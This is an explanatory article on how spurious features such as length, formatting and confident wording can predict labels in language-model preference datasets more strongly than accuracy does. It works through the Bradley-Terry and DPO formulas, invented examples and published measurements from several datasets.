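# When a spurious feature is the strongest signal in preference data

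## What is a preference dataset meant to teach, and what else differs within its pairs?

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons that developers use to train language models. Each entry is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers usually train on these pairs after the model has learned to predict text and imitate sample answers, and use them to teach qualities that are hard to state as rules. Most people can tell which of two explanations is more helpful, even if they can't define helpfulness or write the ideal explanation themselves.

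The intended feature is the property a preference dataset is meant to teach, such as accuracy or helpfulness. Two responses rarely differ in that property alone. One may also be longer, use headings and bullet points, sound more confident, or agree with the user. Such a property is a spurious feature when it helps predict the label but should not determine which response is better. The training algorithm receives the two responses and a label, but not the reason for the choice.

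In one preference pair from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt is a question about how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other runs to several paragraphs, cites a government website and gets the number of electors wrong. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count the first response as better because it is honest, but the models they had trained to score responses strongly favoured the second. The test was harsh because people wrote both responses by hand, and they had trained the scoring models only on machine-written ones. Still, the responses differ in accuracy, length, confidence and willingness to answer, and a label that only marks one as better doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

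### Where the labels come from

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all of its pairs, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues instead had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn and pick the more helpful and honest one. The researchers dropped every comparison in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the dataset has no ties. Workers and researchers agreed on about 63% of labels. The researchers did not expect workers to check facts, and workers often chose responses containing links that did not work.

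Other pairs come from public websites where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 6,858 comparisons of generated web pages from one such site, Arena. The French government runs another for French-language conversations. Developers can also use a language model to do the labelling. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an AI judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness.

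Preference pairs can even be built without a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took every chosen response from a small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one in the same family, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, a leading open model whose pairs relied on much stronger models to write and score responses.

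A "chosen" label may record a contractor's ranking, a passing visitor's vote or the size of the model that wrote the text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, since a labeller may mistake length for helpfulness or reward a confident wrong answer. High agreement between labellers would not rule this out. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that raters can agree because they have all converged on the same surface cues.

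### From pairs to a trained model

The usual way to learn from pairs is to train a reward model, which gives each response a single number as its score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has score s(A) and response B has score s(B), then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair depends only on the margin, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that this margin implies. The loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2, 0.69 for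 a margin of zero, and 2.13 for a margin of −2.

Reward model training depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If a score is a weighted sum of features, any feature with the same value in both responses cancels out, so training depends only on the feature differences, meaning each feature's value in the chosen response minus its value in the rejected one. Developers then train the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

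Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result. For any reward r and penalty strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this gives

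r = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels in the margin, leaving a loss that applies directly to the policy. In effect, a response's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the policy's probability of writing it.

An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that a policy can learn the direction of the difference within a pair, such as "more headings", and follow it far beyond anything in the data. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. They then trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The average rose to 81.1. It fell to 1.1 when the labels were reversed, and stayed at 6.1 when both responses had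 three headings. Training the model to imitate the three-heading responses brought the average down to 4.4. Headings were the intended feature here, but DPO would have treated an accidental difference the same way.

### The assumption behind the pairs

Anyone who trains on pairs to teach accuracy assumes that the difference in accuracy outweighs the incidental differences between the responses. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a recent open model, the value of preference data depends mainly on the difference between the two responses and much less on how good either one is. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, set a stricter standard, under which no spurious feature should predict the label at all. For example, someone who saw only the formatting of two responses should guess the chosen one correctly half the time.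 Real datasets often miss that standard, so in practice developers hope only that formatting predicts the label less well than accuracy does.

Even an obvious intended contrast may contribute less to what a model learns than the dataset's builders suppose. In mathematics, the natural pair ranks a right answer over a wrong one. For *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs from 3,500 problems in all four arrangements: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. Accuracy on mathematics tests rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Right over wrong did best, but even wrong over right brought a gain. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the learning to the quality of the reasoning steps, which is hardly a spurious feature but is different from the one the labels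 recorded.

### Two ways for a spurious feature to predict the label

The simpler way for a spurious feature to predict preferences is for annotators to reward it directly. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site, warns that some visitors may not read both responses carefully and may vote on length, tone or formatting. The paper offers this as a caution rather than a measured result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wording can sway a rating. One annotator gave 100 out of 100 to a request about tampering with a reactor's boron controls and 0 to another that asked for the same thing in different technical terms. Expertise doesn't fully prevent this. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of clinicians' choices between medical answers than accuracy and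 harmlessness did.

A spurious feature can also predict the label even when every annotator ignores it, because it accompanies quality in the data, sometimes because of the subject matter itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that complete answers usually need elaboration, so a dataset will contain few that are both complete and short, and a model has little evidence of which property matters. They tested the effect of such overlap with two genuine qualities, truthfulness and instruction following, and computed the labels from a fixed formula. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.9 in the training pairs, a reward model ordered 67.6% of new pairs correctly if the correlation still held in them, and 57.8% if it was negative. A model trained on pairs in which the qualities were uncorrelated ordered 69.3% and 64.5% correctly.

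A feature can also predict the chosen response merely because of which model wrote it. Suppose the larger of two models always supplies the chosen response, and it uses bullet points in 70% of its answers while the smaller uses them in 30%. Curci and colleagues prove that a guesser who picks whichever response has such a feature, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability ½ + ½ × (the gap between the two rates). Here that is 70%, even if no annotator cared about bullet points. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change the gap. Adding responses from many other models shrinks it, unless stronger models in general share the habit, as they may with longer answers.

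The distinction matters for repairs. More careful annotators would stop rewarding bullet points, but they could not stop a better model from using them.

### A thousand invented pairs

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 preference pairs built to teach accuracy, the two responses in every pair differ in both accuracy and formatting. The chosen response is more accurate in 65% of pairs and better formatted in 80%, and the two advantages occur independently. A feature difference of +1 means that the feature favours the chosen response, and −1 means that it favours the rejected one.

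| What favours the chosen response | Accuracy difference | Formatting difference | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and formatting | +1 | +1 | 520 |
| Formatting only | −1 | +1 | 280 |
| Accuracy only | +1 | −1 | 130 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 | 70 |

The 130 and the 70 together make 200 conflicting pairs, in which the spurious feature favours the rejected response.

The simplest reward model computes the margin between two responses as an accuracy weight times their accuracy difference plus a formatting weight times their formatting difference. In 590 pairs, one response is both more accurate and better formatted, and it is chosen 520 times and rejected 70 times. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two fitted weights must therefore add up to log(520/70), or 2.01. In the other 410 pairs, one response is more accurate and the other is better formatted. The better formatted one is chosen 280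 times and the more accurate one 130 times, so the formatting weight must exceed the accuracy weight by log(280/130), or 0.77. The fitted weights are 0.62 for accuracy and 1.39 for formatting.

Whenever the two features disagree, this model scores the tidy, less accurate response higher and gives it a 68% chance of being chosen. Accuracy affects the predicted probability but never reverses the ranking. The fitted model ranks 800 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, the same number as a rule based only on formatting. A model that had learned only what the builder wanted would rank 650 correctly. Its average loss would be 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the fitted model, so training favors the fitted model.

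These weights fit the data correctly, since they make the recorded choices most probable. Ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would give the same weights. They also carry over to DPO in a simplified setting. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a policy's preferences are a weighted sum of features, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences, and β only sets the scale. A real language model has to find its features in the text and may find one more easily than another, so the two weights are only a starting point for predicting what it will learn. The weight on accuracy is still positive, so a policy that could improve both accuracy and polish would gain from both, but the weights do harm when a polished wrong answer competes with a plain right one.

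The table would look the same whether annotators liked formatting for its own sake or a more accurate model happened to format well.

### Who decides that a feature is spurious

The table also doesn't show that formatting is the spurious feature. If a company had built these pairs to teach tidy layout, the same weights would count as a success.

Statistics defines a spurious correlation as one that is not causal. This definition is not enough for preference data, because an annotator who picks a response for its length has made length a cause of the label. Moya and colleagues therefore call features spurious "by design" if they may influence annotators but should not determine what the trained policy does. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed how researchers use the word and found few who relied on the causal definition. Researchers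 objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a human would not have used it, or because it did harm. These reasons can conflict. A preference for longer answers may hold on new data, and many people share it, yet length is irrelevant to a question with a one-word answer.

Researchers disagree about whether preference data should teach a policy anything about length. Curci and colleagues list length, along with formatting, among the features to which a policy should be indifferent. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a measure of pair quality, counts verbosity as a relevant feature, like correctness, and treats certainty and structure of presentation as irrelevant. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users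 sometimes ask for more detail. Suppressing length everywhere therefore removes something of value. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

A narrower target seems more defensible. *One Bias After Another* (2026) allows scores to correlate with length but asks that length make no difference once correctness is held fixed, so that padding cannot lift a wrong answer over a right one. This test is clear for school mathematics, where the same solution can take one line or a page, but for an essay or a story it is much harder to say what to hold fixed. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) has researchers openly declare which features they treat as spurious. Its list for crowd votes on creative writing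 has 70 entries, including staccato paragraphs and the number of dialogue punctuation marks. The paper notes that controlling for these features changes what the remaining preferences measure. For example, a reader who votes for the story with more dialogue may do so because they like dialogue.

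## How can one tell which feature separates the pairs most sharply?

After deciding which features are spurious, a dataset's builder then compares them with the intended one. "The strongest feature" can mean the one that differs in the most pairs, the one whose difference best predicts the label, or the one that a trained model relies on most. Counting how often a feature differs requires only the responses. Measuring how well it predicts the label also requires the labels, and finding out how much a model relies on it requires testing a trained model.

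### Frequency and prediction

The plainest measure of prediction is single-feature accuracy. It counts only the pairs in which the feature differs, and asks how often it favours the chosen response:

single-feature accuracy = pairs with a positive feature difference / pairs with a nonzero feature difference

In the thousand invented pairs, single-feature accuracy is 80% for formatting and 65% for factual accuracy, and both features differ in every pair. If formatting instead differed in only 300 pairs and favoured the chosen response in 240 of them, its single-feature accuracy would still be 80%. But guessing from formatting, and tossing a coin for the other 700 pairs, would give about 590 correct answers, compared with 650 from guessing by factual accuracy.

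Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, combine the two quantities. Their toolkit has a language model judge which response in each pair shows a trait more, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers. The relevance of a trait is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one response. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, then compares those picks with the human choices. When the responses appear in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals twice the single-feature accuracy minus one, so

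strength = relevance × (2 × single-feature accuracy − 1)

For a feature that a response either has or lacks, strength is the gap between its rate in chosen responses and its rate in rejected ones. The same gap determines how often the guesser described by Curci and colleagues is right. The rarer formatting difference would have a strength of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and factual accuracy would have a strength of 0.30.

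On this scale, structured formatting scored 0.17 and factual correctness 0.11 in votes from Arena. The comparison somewhat understates correctness, as it would any intended feature that is hard to judge. A judge can see headings at a glance but may misjudge facts, and random errors pull single-feature accuracy towards 50%. If a judge picked the wrong response as more accurate in a fifth of pairs, a true single-feature accuracy of 65% would be measured as 59%.

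### Holding length constant

Single-feature accuracy combines a feature's own effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, exactly one response in each pair has headings. The response with headings is longer in 800 pairs, and annotators choose it in 600 of them. It is shorter in the other 200, and they choose it in 80. Overall, responses with headings win 68% of the time and those without win 32%, a difference of 36 points.

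Length accounts for some of that difference. Among longer responses, those with headings win 75% of the time and those without win 60%. Among shorter responses, the rates are 40% and 25%. With length held constant, responses with headings have a win rate 15 percentage points higher.

Real length differences vary continuously, so Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, make the same comparison with a logistic regression. Call the responses A and B, in random order. Let D be 1 if A shows more of the feature and 0 if B does, and let L be A's word count minus B's, rescaled to a standard unit. The regression fits three numbers, a, b and c:

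P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × D + c × L)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The change in win rate is the average, over all the pairs in which the feature differs, of

σ(a + b + c × L) − σ(a + c × L)

Each pair keeps its actual length difference while the feature moves from B to A. If length had no effect, the result would equal kappa.

A change in win rate doesn't include how often the feature occurs, so both figures are needed. PRISM is a dataset of conversations, many on contentious topics, with a demographically diverse group of people. In PRISM, answering only "yes" lowers the win rate by 32 points but occurs in 3% of pairs, while asserting a definite opinion lowers it by 8 points and occurs in about 22%. After multiplying each effect by its frequency, the effect of asserting an opinion is nearly twice as large as that of answering only "yes". The regression also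 controls only for length, so the effect it attributes to headings can still include the effect of the better-organised argument that often comes with them.

### Finding features that nobody listed

These measures require a list of features, and the strongest one may not be on it. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Findeis and others, has a language model read pairs and propose principles that might explain the choices. When Movva and colleagues ran it on Arena votes, none of its ten leading principles mentioned Markdown formatting, which has one of the larger effects in that dataset.

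Their own method starts by using an embedding model to convert the text of each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting B's numbers from A's represents how the two responses differ, but not in a form a person can read. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from 32 features, only about four of which may be active in a typical pair. This restriction pushes each feature to represent one recurring kind of difference, and the feature's sign shows which response has more of it. They train a separate autoencoder for each dataset.

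Next, to name each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature has an extreme value and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different examples, producing five descriptions. A second model, given only a description, decides which response the description fits better in each of 300 other pairs. The description's fidelity is the correlation between those decisions and the autoencoder's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if that correlation could be due to chance. On Arena, 22 of the 32 features remained.

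Only the last step uses the labels. The researchers run the regression for each feature and find that 7 of the 22 on Arena predict which response people chose.

To test how much the features capture together, Movva and colleagues used them to predict labels and measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives response A a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where people chose A than in one where they chose B. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on average, ranging from 93% on Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected. A ranking of named features is therefore nearly complete for Arena but omits most of what predicts the label in HH-RLHF.

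The researchers also compared the features with annotators' written reasons, which the method never used. A language model judged that the written reason matched at least one of the four active features in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The 33.3% match rate suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to fit almost any reason, though the gap is still large.

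Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, before the analysis, so their rankings can compare formatting with tone or directness but provide little evidence about whether formatting outweighs correctness. Restoring those prompts might not fix this, since an embedding may barely change when a wrong digit replaces a right one.

### What a dataset can measure at all

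Developers can find and name the features without labels, so they can learn which preferences a dataset can measure before paying annotators. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the annotators' votes can't show whether they prefer formal responses.

Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with Community Alignment, another dataset about values, and showed that the features separating responses depend heavily on how the responses were generated. Annotators in both were told to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models at a high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. They differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with "diverse values". These keep a fairly steady style but differ in content, such as whether they stress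 practical steps, social justice or the environment. A developer who wants to teach a model content preferences from PRISM-like responses may therefore have few content differences to work with, however carefully people vote.

A correlation can also mislead about why annotators reject a response. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. Dislike of environmentalism seems an unlikely cause, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. They probably rejected such responses for missing the point. For example, when a beginner asks how to build a website, one response opens with the environmental impact of web hosting.

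A reward model might still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment. As Movva and colleagues note, a feature doesn't have to cause people's choices for a model to learn it.

### Features written as code

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) write each feature as a line of code, which makes it exact and easy to rerun. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each with a test that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter selects patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and keeps those that are also associated with it in the rest.

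One measure is the odds ratio, which divides the odds that a response with the feature is chosen by the odds that a response without it is chosen. Odds ratios look more dramatic than accuracies. If every pair has exactly one formatted response and people choose it 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 with formatting and 1 to 4 without, so the odds ratio is 16.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to RewardBench 2, a six-part test set for reward models. The table gives one pattern from each part where they found any.

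| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern in the response | Label it predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | Apologetic wording | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

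In the factuality part of the test set, Markdown headings predict the chosen response. In the focus part, having more than three bullet points predicts the rejected one, with an odds ratio of 6.11. An average over the whole test set could hide both patterns. Some of the largest figures may not point to spurious features. Apologies in the safety part, for example, may simply accompany correct refusals, in which case they mark the intended feature.

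A line of code can count words and bullet points, but it can't check whether an answer is true. So UNMASK can find candidates for the spurious feature without measuring the intended feature they compete with. For the same reason, the empty result for precise instruction following may mean that those responses have no surface pattern, or that they have one code can't express.

### What the trained model follows

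A feature may predict the labels well and still have little influence on a model trained on them. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no model on RewardBench 2, but they tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on a simpler task. Both were trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers edited each of ten patterns out of the sentences, tried to keep the correct answer unchanged, and measured how much the predicted probability changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Three patterns that moved BERT's predictions by about 7 to 10 points had almost no effect on RoBERTa's.

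The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the test on both models. This is weaker evidence against the pattern than it seems, because the test used only 27 distinct examples, and removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the confirmed patterns did.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in reward models. They showed GPT-4o two responses, one scored higher by a reward model, and asked which behaviours explained the difference. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. A good explanation should name a behaviour that raises the score when added and lowers it when removed. Requiring both results guards against edits that improve or damage any text. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35%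 to 38% of the time, so a difference that stands out to a careful reader is often not the one that affected the score.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on five features: length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to show more of that feature. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the result to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Both versions therefore carry GPT-4o's rewriting habits, which would otherwise appear in only one. Three people judged each pair. For vagueness, where the questions were technical, the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

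They calculated two figures for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the model favours the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

A high skew is not necessarily an error, since people may share the preference. Four reward models favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people mostly did too, and miscalibration was only about 15%. For length, the models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. A model can also match the human rate overall but choose differently on individual pairs. The models favoured agreement with the user about as often as people did, yet went against the human majority in about 41% of those pairs. Across all five features, they went against the majority 39.4% of the time.

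Some of that conflict comes from noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement of 72% to 86% between annotators, but they count a two-to-one vote as 67% agreement and leave out pairs without a majority, so the score can't fall below 67%. The 72% for length implies that only about one pair in six had a unanimous vote, which is less than the one in four expected from three coin tosses. The human majority is therefore an unreliable standard for calling a model wrong on length. It is more reliable on vagueness, where more than half the votes were unanimous.

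Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the feature differences with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Both numbers come from the rewritten pairs, so −0.12 doesn't mean that the training labels penalised these features. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, the structured response was chosen 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured. The researchers suggest that training magnified slight imbalances of this kind. Their numbers fit that explanation, but the people who judged the rewritten pairs had not labelled the training data, so part of the gap may reflect different preferences between the two groups.

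Rewriting has its own weakness, because it rarely changes only one feature. To test length, Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else. In their example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds thirty minutes of jogging or cycling a day, mentions cortisol, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", so it also contains more information and more jargon. Their example of a vague answer is a series of labelled items, whereas the specific answer beside it is continuous prose. Since the same reward models strongly favour structure, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. Counting words, headings and technical terms in the rewritten pairs would show how much each rewrite changed besides the intended feature.

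## How strongly do length, formatting and confident wording separate real pairs?

Developers train on unedited pairs, in which length, formatting, tone and substance all vary at once. A large effect of length or formatting in these pairs doesn't by itself show that the spurious feature is stronger than the intended one. That comparison requires measuring the intended feature on the same pairs, which few analyses do well.

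Movva and colleagues come closest to answering this question. For every feature they could name in seven datasets, they report a length-adjusted change in win rate (the effect) and a frequency (the prevalence). Multiplying the two gives the weighted effect, which allows a rough comparison between common and rare features.

### Length

The simplest test of length is a rule that always picks the longer response. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to three early datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treats the one with more upvotes as chosen. In RLCD, a model wrote both responses under different instructions, such as an added request to "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected one, and no annotators compared them.

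| Dataset | Source of the labels | Accuracy of picking the longer response | Accuracy of a trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparisons | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | Instructions to the model | 63.1% | 80% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the length rule achieves 44% to 50% of each reward model's improvement over guessing, a large share for a rule that ignores what the responses say. Singhal and colleagues had no separate measure of helpfulness for WebGPT or Stack, though, so this doesn't show that length was a stronger signal than the intended feature. In RLCD, the label records which instruction the model received, so the intended feature must be a stronger signal than length unless the model often failed to follow its instructions. The length difference in RLCD can't come from annotators' tastes, and apparently arises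 because models write more when told to be helpful.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports that the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of test pairs in HH-RLHF, the dataset from Bai and colleagues. Bai and colleagues' own judgement, the nearest thing to a measure of the intended feature, agreed with about 63% of the crowdworkers' labels. Quality as they judged it therefore seems to have predicted the labels only about five percentage points better than length did. However, the two figures come from different samples, and Bai and colleagues may have preferred longer answers themselves.

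Length has a clearer lead in PRISM, though the other features have weak effects. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 responses that 1,396 participants rated from 1 to 100, with each participant seeing up to four answers to the same prompt. It estimates each feature's effect while holding constant the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others shown with it received 5.56 more points. The same increase in relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, and in coherence 1.58. Length also stayed ahead when both answers came from the same model, at 1.84 points against 1.12 for relevance, so participants weren't merely favouring models that write more.

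Chen and colleagues measured relevance by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response. This similarity had almost no association with how helpful participants found the response once the other features were held constant. Length therefore beat a poor proxy for relevance, and might not have beaten relevance as a reader would judge it. Which of 21 models wrote an answer, together with where it appeared on the screen, explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding seven measures meant to capture quality raised this to 22.6%, and adding five others instead, including length and formatting, raised it to 23.1%. Some of the differences between models must be differences in quality, but models also differ in their typical length and style.

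An experiment with lawyers provides the best evidence that length can outweigh quality. Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents, such as memos and checklists, that were excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision and four other respects. Lawyers who compared two versions chose the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But that version was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so either property could explain the choice.

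The researchers then reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent version and regenerated the weaker one to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent version had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new weaker version had about 2,600. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. They chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

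To separate the two influences, suppose that length helps the excellent version as much when it is longer as it hurts when it is shorter, and that nothing else changes. If L is the contribution of length in percentage points and Q is the contribution of everything else, then

win rate before = 50 + Q + L

win rate after = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. The estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the share that remains after removing length is 5.8% to 56.5%, so quality may have mattered slightly more than length. A longer memo may also contain more useful analysis, in which case part of L reflects quality. In the original comparisons, however, a larger gap in length did not noticeably increase the lawyers' preference for the longer version. They may have responded more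 to which document was longer than to how much it added.

Length matters less in some other data. *PiKa* is a synthetic dataset in which a reward model scores five candidate answers to each prompt. *PIKA* (2025) reports that across 5,000 of the dataset's prompts, the chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The longest candidate won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected from a random choice among five. Length therefore helps predict the label, but the figures fit the paper's conclusion that it is not the dominant factor. People also reject longer answers often enough to supply a test set of naturally occurring pairs in which length conflicts with the label. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected Arena pairs in which the human voter rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown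 formatting.

In the preference data behind Tülu 3, Movva and colleagues find that a short, minimal response lowers the win rate by 34 points even after they adjust for word count. The feature occurs in 42% of pairs, and weighted by that frequency its effect is 14.3 points, the largest for any feature in the seven datasets. Some of this effect may still come from length, because their regression gives every extra word the same effect, although going from 5 words to 50 surely matters more than going from 505 to 550. Minimal responses may also lose because they often fail to answer the question.

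The descriptions of such features are also imprecise. On Reddit, where upvotes supply the labels, a feature described as "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" adds 29 points, while one described as "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" subtracts 10. A developer who read only one description would get the wrong idea of what Reddit users like.

### Formatting

The table compares a formatting feature in each of five datasets with one that plausibly reflects quality. Because PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, the second feature there is whether a response helps with a harmful request. All effects and prevalences come from Movva and colleagues.

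| Dataset | Feature | Effect in points | Prevalence | Weighted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% | +8.6 |
| Arena | Direct, content-focused answer without pleasantries | +5 | 14% | +0.7 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of a list | −48 | 16% | −7.7 |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical answer to the question | +36 | 24% | +8.6 |
| PRISM | No lists or step-by-step instructions | +5 | 16% | +0.8 |
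| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% | +10.1 |
| Tülu 3 | No headings, bold text or lists | −13 | 13% | −1.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% | +4.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Prose without numbered lists | −12 | 7% | −0.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Help with a harmful request | −34 | 27% | −9.2 |

Formatting has a clear lead only in Arena, and even there the comparison needs care, because none of the features found is a good measure of quality and Movva and colleagues had already removed the prompts with objectively correct answers. Findeis and colleagues also found a stronger effect for formatting in Arena votes, with strengths of 0.17 for structured formatting and 0.11 for correctness. The two true strengths would be equal if their judge picked the wrong response as more correct in about 18% of the pairs it decided and made no mistakes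 about formatting. A spurious feature therefore probably beats the intended one in Arena, but a plausible rate of judging errors could explain the difference.

Community Alignment has the largest formatting effect, 48 points against prose. But fewer of its pairs contrast prose with lists than practical answers with abstract ones, so the weighted effects of formatting and practicality are similar. A second feature, prose where the user wanted an outline or a letter template, carries a 35-point penalty in 10% of pairs. Adding its weighted effect would put formatting ahead, but the two prose features overlap and were estimated in separate regressions, so the sum would count some of the same preference twice.

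The two analyses of PRISM disagree about whether formatting helps or hurts a response's rating. Chen and colleagues find that lists and headings raise a rating by 1.93 points per standard deviation, while Movva and colleagues find a slight advantage for responses without lists or steps. Movva and colleagues compare the top-rated response with the bottom-rated one and hold only length constant, whereas Chen and colleagues use every rating and also hold the model and other features constant. In both analyses, formatting has a small effect compared with giving an informative answer at all.

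The intended feature also has the larger effect in PKU-SafeRLHF, by a wide margin, and in Tülu 3 among the features shown. Another Tülu 3 feature, a "coherent, structured, instructional response", adds 27 points in 23% of pairs. A developer would want to teach coherence but might not want to teach structure, and we can't tell from the label how much each contributes to the 27 points. HH-RLHF doesn't have this problem, because none of its 24 named features concerns headings or lists. Its responses come from models from 2022 or earlier, which probably rarely used either.

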